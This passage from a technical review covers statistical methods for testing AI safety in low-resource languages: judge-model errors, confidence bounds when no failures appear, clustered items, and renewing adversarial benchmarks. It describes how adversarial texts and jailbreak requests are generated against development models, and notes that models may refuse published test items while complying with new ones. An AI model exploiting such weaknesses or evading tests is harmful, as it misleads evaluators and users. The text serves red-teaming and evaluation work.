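Azime and colleagues also trained a guard model for the prompts. It has 270 million parameters and performs about as well as general guard models up to 30 times its size. Its training data came from the same generator as the test data, so it may perform worse on requests that people write.

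### How far to trust a judge model

The first practical problem is that a judge model may refuse to score an answer. Azime and colleagues tried three judges on a sample of the data and retried each blocked judgement up to three times. For unsafe prompts, Claude Fable 5 blocked 63% of the judgements in English and 71% in the African languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked 5% in English and 36% in the African languages, and GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about 0.1% in both. If a tester drops the blocked answers, the score for an African language is based on a smaller and probably milder set of requests than the score for English.

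Azime and colleagues checked GPT-5.6 Sol's labels in three languages by asking three reviewers per language whether they agreed with the labels. Each reviewer gave 150 verdicts on each kind of label. They agreed with 92% to 95% of the labels in Amharic, 94% to 96% in Swahili and 87% to 90% in Yoruba. The overall claim of more than 87% agreement is accurate, but nobody checked the other seven languages, including Wolof and Twi, which have the least web text. The reviewers also saw GPT-5.6 Sol's label before giving their own opinion, and people tend to accept a plausible label when in doubt. Asking the reviewers to label the answers first would have been a stricter test.

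Most studies have weaker checks than this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, and found 650 papers on language models as judges. Only 49 of them also mentioned multilingual or low-resource work, and a reading of those left 33 in which a model evaluated outputs. Even among these 33, 14 cover no low-resource languages, under a generous definition that includes class 3 of Joshi and colleagues' taxonomy.

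Of the 33 papers, 15 rely on judges from a single model family, and 10 of these use only GPT models. In 23 papers, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, which may have been English. In another two, they tested only the judge's consistency, and in the remaining eight they did not check the judge. Only four papers are about safety or toxicity, and three of them are among the eight without a check.

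The survey makes four recommendations:

1. Validate the judge in each language where it will be used.
2. Have people evaluate at least a small subset of the answers, report the statistical uncertainty, and describe who these people are.
3. Check whether a simpler measure would work as well.
4. Treat cultural competence as separate from competence in the language.

The third recommendation is hardest to apply to refusals. The obvious simple measure is to check answers against a list of refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that". Anyone can inspect the list, and a program applies it the same way every time. But it misses unexpectedly worded refusals, which are likely when a model writes the language badly.

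### When judges disagree with each other

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) compares how six models judge the same answers. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 English requests for financial and similar advice or for automated decisions, and 56 requests about violence, crime and other overt harms. Google Translate then translated the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it refused the request and whether it was safe.

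Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and works for any number of judges:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, an alpha of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Each cell below gives alpha, followed by the simple percentage agreement.

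| Criterion | Overt harm, English | Overt harm, Telugu | Advice, English | Advice, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 / 95% | 0.92 / 96% | 0.40 / 99.8% | 0.05 / 99.2% |
| Helpfulness | 0.78 / 90% | 0.76 / 89% | 0.19 / 90% | 0.37 / 93% |
| Safety | 0.60 / 92% | 0.42 / 90% | −0.04 / 74% | −0.04 / 78% |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.03 / 54% | 0.01 / 59% | 0.19 / 85% | 0.10 / 94% |

For overt harm, the judges agreed almost equally well in English and Telugu about whether the model had refused. They agreed less about whether an answer was safe, especially in Telugu, and hardly at all about cultural sensitivity. For advice, their agreement about safety was slightly below chance even in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges accepted most of it. That disagreement is about what "safe" means,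 so more training in Telugu wouldn't settle it.

The judges agreed on whether the model had refused for 99.2% of the Telugu answers in the advice group, but alpha was only 0.05 because the model almost never refused.

Individual judges were fairly consistent about refusals across the six languages, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.99 for overt harm. They were less consistent about safety, with alphas from 0.37 to 0.80. In one example about advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled an English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe because it contained no warnings, although neither version had any.

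A tester should probably expect worse results than these in practice. The answers were translations of fluent English, so the judges never had to interpret the broken text that a weak model produces. There were also no human labels, so the figures measure agreement among the judges rather than accuracy, and six judges could agree because they all misread the same Telugu idiom.

*Improving methodologies for LLM evaluations across global languages* (2026) reports on the 2025 joint testing exercise by government AI safety institutes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite it among studies suggesting that judge models are unstable measuring instruments. To compare human and model labels in such an exercise, readers need to know how closely they agree in each language and the direction of the errors, since an average can hide both.

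### An audit by language

Aziz and colleagues audited GPT-4o-mini's judgments by having human annotators label 600 of the answers it had judged, 100 in each low-resource language. The annotators agreed with the model on 92.5% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.787. The researchers also measured agreement for each language.

| Language | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 97% | 0.925 |
| Khmer | 95% | 0.857 |
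| Amharic | 95% | 0.827 |
| Yoruba | 91% | 0.750 |
| Sinhala | 89% | 0.712 |
| Burmese | 88% | 0.630 |

The annotators found 127 refusals. The judge recognised 114 of these and missed 13, but it also labelled 32 other answers as refusals. The annotators had an English machine translation of each answer to help them. If they relied on it, a translation error could have misled them, and a fluent translation could have hidden garbled text in the original.

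The audit covered only low-resource languages, so it can't show whether the judge was equally accurate in the others. A difference in accuracy could affect the measured gap between the two groups. Aziz and colleagues also relabelled the answers with two multilingual guard models, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, and the results changed greatly for some languages. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, followed by the share of harmless requests refused.

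| Model and language | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Guard model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 92.7% / 0.4% | 97.2% / 0.4% (PolyGuard) |
| Llama, Korean | 50.5% / 0.0% | 95.6% / 1.0% (PolyGuard) |
| Qwen, Sinhala | 41.4% / 11.6% | 38.1% / 28.6% (Qwen3Guard) |
| Qwen, Burmese | 29.5% / 8.4% | 31.8% / 26.8% (Qwen3Guard) |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests was 42 points lower in Korean than in English. With PolyGuard as the judge, the gap was less than two points. Nobody audited the Korean answers, so we don't know which judge was more accurate. In Burmese, the choice of judge mostly affected the scores for harmless requests. Qwen's refusal rate was 21 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, but only 5 points higher when Qwen3Guard did. One possible reason is that Qwen3Guard counted some garbled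 answers as refusals, which GPT-4o-mini was instructed not to do.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, the refusal rate can be corrected. Epidemiologists use the same method for imperfect medical tests. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and $c$ its specificity, the share of other answers that it correctly labels as non-refusals. If the true refusal rate is $p$, the observed rate $q$ is made up of recognised refusals and false ones:

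$$q = p\,s + (1 - p)(1 - c)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose the judge labels 60% of the answers in a low-resource language as refusals, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true refusal rate is $(0.60 + 0.70 - 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 - 1) = 0.30 / 0.65$, or about 46%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 462 are real refusals. The judge labels 439 of them correctly and mislabels 161 other answers as refusals, for a total of 600.

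The error also makes the robustness gap look smaller than it is. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity in English are both 0.98, an observed rate of 90% corresponds to a true rate of about 92%. The measured gap is therefore 30 points, but the true gap is about 46.

Garbled answers can lower specificity in this way. If the judge counts them as refusals, the refusal rate is too high and the model looks safer than it is. Counting them as non-refusals avoids this error, but readers who assume that every non-refusal is harmful help may then think the model is more harmful than it is. This formula can't correct that misreading, because the non-refusal label is correct. The tester has to report garbled answers as a separate category.

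In the audit by Aziz and colleagues, the judge correctly identified 114 of 127 refusals (sensitivity 0.898) and 441 of 473 non-refusals (specificity 0.932). They conclude that the judge's errors make the refusal rates too high, which is true for the audited sample as a whole. But if these error rates apply equally to harmful and harmless requests, correcting for them slightly raises the average refusal rate for harmful requests in low-resource languages, from 43.9% to 44.7%, and lowers the average for harmless requests from 9.8% to 3.7%. Mislabeling non-refusals as refusals affects the results most where refusals are rare, because there are more non-refusals to mislabel. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true refusal rate of about 40%.

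That assumption may be wrong. If most of the 32 false refusals were in answers to harmful requests, the corrected rate for harmful requests would be lower than 43.9%. A table of the judge's errors for each kind of request would settle this.

The pooled error rates also don't fit some individual languages. The judge labelled 4.4% of Qwen's answers to harmful Amharic requests as refusals, and the formula corrects this to about −3%, which is impossible. With a specificity of 0.932, the judge would label about 7% of answers as refusals even if the model never refused. Its specificity for Qwen's Amharic answers must therefore have been higher, at least 0.956 or so. To correct a model's score, a tester needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each language, and preferably for each model. Kappa isn't enough because it doesn't show the direction of the errors.

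### Ways to depend less on one judge

A tester can avoid judging free-form answers by giving the model two fixed answers and measuring which it finds more probable. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, used this method in June to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. They tested six models in 38 languages. For each prompt they wrote one answer that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated the average log-probability per token of each:

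$$\text{average} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the probabilities the model gives them, each based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing answer has the higher score. Averaging prevents shorter answers from scoring higher only because they have fewer tokens. Suppose the book club's chatbot gives an eight-token refusal a total log-probability of −16 and a four-token spoiler a total of −10. The spoiler is more probable, but the refusal has the higher average, −2.0 compared with −2.5.

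All six models were 11 to 36 percentage points more sycophantic in languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese than in high-resource languages. The models didn't have to write anything, so garbled answers couldn't affect the result.

The wording of the answers can affect the model's choice, although Shah and colleagues claim that the method completely separates safety from fluency. If the translation of one answer sounds more natural, the model may prefer it for that reason. Tokenisation can also matter because the later pieces of a long word are often easy to predict, which raises the answer's average score. Two fluent speakers per language checked the translations, but mainly for meaning and logical structure. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, and preferring a refusal to one other answer doesn't show that the model would write a refusal itself.

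Translating the answers into English before judging them is easier, and it lets the tester use judges in the language where they have been tested most. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that refusal labels were fairly stable across languages, which suggests that a good translation seldom changes whether an answer is judged a refusal. However, a translation program can turn broken Amharic into smooth English, or lose the "not" in a refusal. The tester should therefore record the answer's language and readability before translating it.

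Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of three judges, each right 90% of the time, is right about 97% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if they all misjudge the same answers. Judges from different companies may have learned from much of the same scarce text in a low-resource language, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Their disagreements are still useful for choosing which answers to show to a native speaker.

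Native speakers are the best judges of whether an answer is readable and what it does, but few projects can afford to have them label thousands. They can instead label a sample for each language without seeing the judge's labels. Where refusals are rare, a random sample may contain too few to estimate sensitivity. The tester can then draw 100 answers that the judge called refusals and 100 that it didn't, and calculate

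$$p = q\,a + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $a$ is the share of the first group that the speakers call refusals, and $b$ is their share of the second. If the judge's refusal rate is 60%, and the speakers find 73 refusals in the first group and 6 in the second, the true rate is again about 46%. The speakers can use the same 200 answers to estimate how much of the text is garbled or in another language, as long as the tester weights the two groups in the same way.

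## What a small benchmark can and cannot establish about safety

A tester can use a finished benchmark to make claims of very different strength about a model. Each claim in this table needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This failure exists | One valid item on which the model fails, and which others can reproduce |
| The model fails this often on these items | Results for every item, scored by a stated rule |
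| Model A is more robust than model B | Both models' results on the same items, and the uncertainty of the difference |
| The model is weaker in this language than in English | Equivalent items and equally accurate scoring in both languages |
| The model is safe in this language | Results for every request anyone might make, and agreement on what counts as safe |

A benchmark can prove that a failure exists with a single example, but it can never prove that a model is safe, because the model may fail on the next request. An attack program has the same limit, since it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible changes to a text.

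### Counting failures

To show that a failure exists, a tester should record the exact input, output, model version and settings, and ask a speaker of the language to confirm that the item is valid. Because a chat model's answers vary between attempts, the tester should also repeat the request and report how often the model complied, for example in three attempts out of ten.

CINO-base mislabelled 179 of the 345 news titles in AdvTS, the Tibetan benchmark of altered texts. That count has no statistical uncertainty, but using it to estimate the failure rate on similar titles introduces some. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set and estimating how much the score would change with another draw.

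Collecting more answers to each question removes only part of this uncertainty. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

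The report also has to make clear what the tester counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The model answered each of 328 prompts five times, and for four prompts it gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt (1.2%) but not per answer, which would be closer to what users experience.

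### Comparing three models on AdvTS

Cao and colleagues tested three sizes of CINO on the 345 news titles and 248 sentiment sentences in AdvTS. They scored each model by averaging its accuracies on the two tasks. The intervals in the table are calculated from their results.

| Model | News titles | Sentiment | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINO-small | 49.3% | 62.9% | 56.1% | 52.1% to 60.1% |
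| CINO-base | 48.1% | 63.3% | 55.7% | 51.7% to 59.7% |
| CINO-large | 53.6% | 60.9% | 57.3% | 53.2% to 61.3% |

If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of texts, the standard error of the average is

$$SE = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1} + \frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{n_2}}$$

The standard error for CINO-small is 2.04 percentage points, so its 95% interval extends 4.0 points either way (1.96 standard errors). The three models' averages differ by at most 1.5 points, so each model's score is well inside the other two models' intervals.

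Ranking two models depends on the uncertainty of the difference between their scores, which is larger than the uncertainty of either score if the errors are independent. CINO-large leads CINO-base by 1.5 points with a margin of error of 5.7. The interval runs from −4.1 to 7.2 points, so the larger model could be somewhat worse or clearly better. A tester would need about 17,000 texts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points.

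The average also hides that CINO-large did best on the titles and worst on sentiment, while CINO-base did the opposite. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable either, because chance is about 8% on the titles but 50% on sentiment.

These intervals rely on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this approximation makes intervals too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred items. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. AdvTS is large enough for this to matter little, especially with accuracies near 50%.

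### Comparing the models text by text

The margin of 5.7 points ignores the fact that all three models labelled the same texts. Some texts are hard for every model, and these shared difficulties cancel out when a tester compares two models text by text. Suppose that only model A is right on $b$ of the $n$ texts and only model B is right on $c$ of them. The difference in accuracy is $(b - c)/n$, and its standard error is

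$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

When two models are tested on the same texts, those that both get right or both get wrong don't add to the margin of error on the difference between their scores. On the news titles, CINO-large was right on 19 more texts than CINO-base, a lead of 5.5 points. Without pairing the results text by text, the margin of error is 7.4 points. If CINO-large alone was right on 39 titles and CINO-base alone on 20, the paired margin is 4.3 points, and the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the numbers were 79 and 60, the paired margin would be 6.7 points, and the lead could be due to chance.

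The published totals don't show which case is real, but Cao and colleagues have released their models and data, so a tester could find out. The tester would still need to be cautious, because three pairs of models and two tasks allow six comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would pass the 95% standard by chance about a quarter of the time.

Comparing the models item by item still can't confirm their ranking by average score. The totals imply that CINO-large and CINO-base disagreed on at least 19 titles and 6 sentiment sentences. Even if they disagreed on nothing else, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points, as large as the difference between their average scores.

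Comparisons are even harder when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails on 0.5% of prompts and one that fails on 1%.

### What the AdvTS score leaves out

A model can do badly on AdvTS because the changes mislead it, or because it would have mislabelled the original texts too. CINO-base labelled 48.1% of the altered titles correctly. If it labels 80% of the original titles correctly, the changes lowered its accuracy by about 32 points, but if it labels 55% correctly, they lowered it by only about 7. Its accuracy on all 927 test titles was 67.3% in an earlier study, but the titles in AdvTS may be easier or harder than the rest. Running the models on the unaltered titles would take almost no effort and would show how much the changes lower accuracy.

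The texts also come from attacks on a different model, Tibetan-BERT, and were included because they changed its label. Tibetan-BERT would therefore do very badly on AdvTS, so the benchmark can't fairly compare it with CINO. CINO's score measures whether changes that mislead Tibetan-BERT also mislead CINO. Someone attacking CINO would look for changes that mislead CINO itself, as Cao and colleagues did in a separate experiment.

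| Model | AdvTS titles | Largest drop when attacked directly, titles | AdvTS sentiment | Largest drop when attacked directly, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINO-small | 49.3% | 57.2 points | 62.9% | 43.0 points |
| CINO-base | 48.1% | 57.0 points | 63.3% | 47.3 points |
| CINO-large | 53.6% | 54.3 points | 60.9% | 51.0 points |

If CINO-base started from the same 67.3% on titles, the 57.0-point drop under direct attack leaves it with about 10%, far below its 48.1% on AdvTS. Its accuracy on valid texts made against it should lie between the two. The 10% is probably too low, because no annotator checked the texts from the direct attacks and many may be invalid, while the AdvTS figure is probably too high because the attacks behind it did not target CINO.

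The direct attacks give some support to the reversal in the AdvTS scores. CINO-large lost the least accuracy on titles and the most on sentiment, which fits its rank on each half of the benchmark.

### Comparing a language with English

A tester can use the same paired method to compare languages by matching each request with its translation. This accounts for chance, but the translations or the scoring can also cause a gap between languages.

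*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) illustrates how little a small comparison can settle. It describes a probe that machine-translated 100 requests from an English benchmark and used a small guard model to score the answers. The guard model flagged no unsafe answers in English and some in every other language. The study acknowledges that it can't determine how many of these were due to translation errors, classifier errors, scarce pretraining text or cultural framing. Even the English result is weak evidence, since zero failures in 100 requests is consistent with a true failure rate of 3%.

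*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) is an example of a more careful comparison. It measures how the drawbacks of safety training differ between languages. The researchers used two automatic measures to rate the quality of every translated prompt, and native speakers rated 50 prompts per language for naturalness and fidelity. The researchers then translated the models' answers back into English and judged them again. The average result hardly changed, but the new scores for individual answers correlated only at about 0.8 with the old ones.

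Zhang and colleagues argue that strange wording from translation errors is unlikely, on its own, to explain why some model families were less safe in English and others in low-resource languages, because all the models received the same translations. This suggests that the difference between two models' safety gaps between languages is more reliable than the size of either gap. The argument isn't conclusive, because one model may handle strange wording better than another.

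Scoring adds uncertainty that the usual confidence intervals leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines how results vary with the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. In two applications, to safety and to political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. At that rate, a reported margin of error of 4 points should be about 9 to 13. Adding items doesn't help, because a judge's bias affects them all.

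### When a model passes every item

If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval of 0% to 0% for the failure rate, which wrongly implies that the test has proved the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues use this case to show why small benchmarks need other methods.

The right calculation is simple. If the model fails on a share $p$ of such requests, and the requests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

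$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 requests this is 0.99%. A service that receives 50,000 similar requests could therefore give harmful answers to about 500 of them, even though the model passed every test item.

| Requests, with no failures | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The top row matters for tests that cover many kinds of harm. If the 300 requests are split into ten categories of 30, finding no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% in any one category. The bounds hold only if the scorer catches every harmful answer. If a judge model catches only 80% of them, the bound for 300 requests rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%.

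Kaur argues against dismissing clean results. With 520 prompts, a model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to pass them all as one that fails 1% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. But when the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, and a clean result barely helps distinguish them. Small benchmarks are therefore useful for checking common failures but can do little to rule out rare ones.

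A test with no failures can show, at most, that the failure rate is below a limit chosen beforehand. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies this rule to an automatic evaluator. The evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, which put the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance set in advance. The same result would not have been enough for a tolerance of 10%.

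Even with a larger sample, the bound would not prove a model safe, because it applies only to requests like those in the test. A model could refuse every plainly worded request but comply when a user disguises the purpose or writes in slang. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems whose guarantee also covers only a defined range of inputs.

### Items that share a scenario

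The calculations so far treat every item as independent. In AfriGuard, each scenario has four prompts, so a model that knows nothing about a particular local fraud may mishandle several prompts at once. Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect. If each group has $m$ items and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, then $n$ items are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

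independent ones. With 1,000 prompts in groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, this is $1{,}000 / 2.5 = 400$.

The correlation depends on how similar the items are. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it on two English-language benchmarks. It was 0.74 among versions of one school maths problem with different names and numbers, but 0.037 among programming tasks from the same software project. At those values, 1,000 prompts in groups of four would count as about 310 and 900 independent prompts, respectively.

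Qiu also measured this effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 maths problems. The model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem in a set came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. The usual 95% intervals didn't widen with ten templates, and they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Grouping also weakens results with no failures. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports that an AI system never broke one rule in 456 runs, which covered only 114 different tasks. Counting each task as one independent unit raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 0.66% to 2.6%. If a model had no failures on 300 harmful requests drawn from 75 scenarios, the same cautious method would raise the bound from 1.0% to 3.9%.

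Translations of the same item also form a group. Miller found that clustered standard errors for a test of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, were 1.88 times as large as the usual ones. An average over several low-resource languages is therefore less precise than it would be if all the answers were independent. The AdvTS intervals may be too narrow for a similar reason. Cao and colleagues ran five versions of their attacks on the same test texts, so one original text could have supplied several items. If the items came in pairs with a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would grow from 4.0 to 4.9 points.

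A tester can account for groups by repeatedly resampling whole groups to calculate the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with sets of paraphrases. The method fails when there are very few groups. When all 40 programming tasks in Qiu's experiment came from one project, the method never produced an interval that contained the true score. For the same reason, 300 requests about a single topic can't show how much results would vary between topics.

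### Whether the items represent the language

A very large benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts. They found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About one in eight relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. The reviewers point out that a small, well-designed dataset can have higher validity than a large one.

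The most serious gap in safety tests for low-resource languages is probably in which harms they cover. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from their review that translated English benchmarks don't adequately represent harms rooted in local culture. They describe a study in which an open model from OpenAI, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English wouldn't include questions about those products, because people don't ask about them in English.

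Translation can also make a test milder if the translation model refuses harmful-looking requests, a risk noted in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026). If the worst requests drop out in Hausa but remain in English, the tested model will look safer in Hausa than it is. Kaur mentions a similar problem in a Chinese benchmark, whose 2,100-question version omits questions with highly sensitive keywords because commercial services might block them.

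Results from prompts in a language's standard variety, such as the Albanian prompts described earlier, may not apply to its dialects or slang. To check how well tests match everyday use, Kaur compared prompts from two English safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. They could still be a good sample of malicious requests, but testers have no large public collection of such requests to compare them with, even in English.

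Generalising from a few languages to all low-resource languages is riskier still. Llama's refusal rate averaged 32.5% across the six low-resource languages tested by Aziz and colleagues, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points based on the number of answers alone. But the rates varied widely between languages, so if we treat the six as a random sample of low-resource languages, the margin grows to about 15 points. The average for all low-resource languages could then be anywhere from 18% to 47%. Even this range is optimistic, because the researchers needed languages that a translation program covers, and most languages with almost no data would not qualify.

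Results for small open models don't transfer to the strongest systems. In the tests by Azime and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B lost far more safety outside English than GPT-5.6 Luna did. But when a stronger model does fail, it may give more useful help to someone who wants to cause harm. A tester therefore has to run the benchmark on the system that people will use.

A public benchmark can end up in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues note that this is likely even when developers act in good faith. The model may then refuse the published requests because it has seen them before, while still complying with new requests about the same harms. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private so that a tester can compare scores on private and public items.

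### Whether to use an imperfect benchmark

A small benchmark's score is worth publishing despite its many weaknesses. For most low-resource languages, a proper benchmark is years away, and people will use the models in the meantime. Without a test in the local language, developers and buyers are likely to rely on English results, which are a worse guide than 300 imperfect requests in the right language. A small test can also prove that particular failures exist, and a developer can start to fix these without knowing how common they are.

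Kaur compares small safety benchmarks to early drug trials, which were often too small to detect rare side effects. Regulators at first took the absence of reported harm as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, they still valued trials, but began to demand larger and better-planned ones and to limit the claims that a trial of a given size could support.

Publishing a score can create false assurance. If a developer announces that its model refused 100% of harmful requests in Amharic, a school or ministry may conclude that the model is safe for Amharic speakers and stop looking for problems. Those speakers could then be worse off than if nobody had tested the model, because people would probably be more cautious with an untested one. A high score can also remove the pressure to pay for a better test. The danger is greatest for languages with only one benchmark, since no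 second result can contradict the score.

The risk of false reassurance is a strong objection to publishing a bare percentage, but a weaker one to testing. A clean result can mislead readers into thinking a model is safe, so it should never appear without an upper bound on the failure rate and a description of what the test left out. A report that a model failed on 40 valid requests can't mislead anyone in this way. If the intended readers will see only a pass mark, it would be better to publish the failures and no overall score.

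### What a report should state

Kaur's reporting template for tests that find no failures has more than 20 entries, and Bean and colleagues offer an eight-part checklist. A small project may not manage all of this, but it can at least state the facts in the left column below. The right column shows how far the published AdvTS results include them.

| What to state | In the AdvTS results |
|---|---|
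| Exact versions of the models | Yes, for all three sizes of CINO |
| Language variety and source of the items | Two named datasets, one translated from Chinese, with no information on dialect |
| Number of items, and of separate originals or scenarios | 345 and 248 items, number of originals not given |
| Who checked the items, by what rule, and how often they agreed | Three annotators and a unanimous rule, agreement not given |
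| Score for each task, with an interval | Scores without intervals |
| Accuracy on the same texts before the changes | Not given |
| Model that the attacks targeted | Tibetan-BERT |
| Results of attacks on the tested model | Given, for texts that nobody checked |
| What the test doesn't cover | Not given |

A report on harmful requests should also give the refusal rate for matched harmless requests, the share of garbled answers, the number of attempts per request, and the judge's error rates in that language. The result can be short, for example: "In June, version 2 of the model refused all 300 harmful requests, written in Standard Albanian from 75 scenarios. For similar requests, the failure rate could still be as high as 4%. The model also refused 6% of the matched harmless requests. The test did not cover dialects, slang or disguised requests."

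## Renewing the benchmark and testing whether a repair worked

A fixed set of adversarial texts becomes less informative as it ages. Developers may have trained later models on it, and even a model that has never seen the texts may resist them because they exploit another model's weaknesses. Cao and colleagues give the example of AdvGLUE, an English benchmark whose texts were generated against two older models, BERT and RoBERTa. When other researchers later used it to test ChatGPT, ChatGPT did best, but part of its lead may be because the texts were not generated against it.

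Results on AdvTS suggest that this effect can be large. All of its news titles had misled Tibetan-BERT, but the CINO models labelled about half of them correctly.

### The HITL-GAT loop

Cao and colleagues built AdvTS with a system called HITL-GAT, which they designed so that testers could keep renewing a benchmark. One round has four stages:

1. Fine-tune an older model and a new one on the same labelled datasets.
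2. Run the attack programs on the classifiers made from the older model.
3. Filter the altered texts automatically, then have annotators reject the invalid ones.
4. Test the new model on the remaining texts, and average its accuracy over the datasets.

When a new model or dataset appears, the tester starts again at stage 1. For a new attack program, the tester only needs to restart from stage 2. Most of the process is automated, but stage 3 needs people who read the language well, so the tester can renew the benchmark only as often as they are available.

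The Tibetan case study covers one round, with Tibetan-BERT as the older model and CINO as the new one. Both models date from 2022, so the study can't show how quickly adversarial texts age.

The loop's main weakness is stage 2, because attacks on the older model will expose the new model's own flaws only by luck. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier project that avoided this problem. People wrote questions to defeat a question-answering system, and in the second round they wrote one set against the old system and another against a newer one. The researchers then tested all their systems on both sets. A Tibetan tester could do the same by attacking both models and recording which model each text was made to attack.

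Another option is to generate the texts against several models and test different ones. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, did this for harmful requests in English. They used four small open models as development models to generate and select the requests, then gave the same final set to every model under test. The most successful requests, those that had worked on the most development models, drew harmful answers from ten other models 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a random selection. But the random selection distinguished better between models, giving non-overlapping confidence intervals for 86.7% of the pairs, against 71.1% for the most successful requests. A benchmark containing only the most successful requests can therefore be a poor way to rank models.

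### A fixed core and a fresh part

Renewing the benchmark creates another problem, because scores on different texts aren't comparable. If last year's model scored 50% on the old version and this year's model scores 47% on the new one, the new model may be weaker or the new texts may be harder.

A tester can keep part of the benchmark fixed, replace the rest in each round, and run both the old and the new model on both parts. Suppose each part has 200 texts, and the fresh ones come from attacks on a third model so that they don't target either model under test. The scores below are invented.

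| | Fixed core | Fresh part |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 45% |
| New model | 70% | 47% |

The old model scores 5 points lower on the fresh part than on the core, which suggests that the fresh texts are slightly harder. The new model scores 23 points lower. The extra 18 points exceed the margin of error of about 14, so the new model probably has an advantage on the core that doesn't carry over to new texts. Its developer may have trained on the core, for example. With only the core, the tester would have reported a 20-point improvement.

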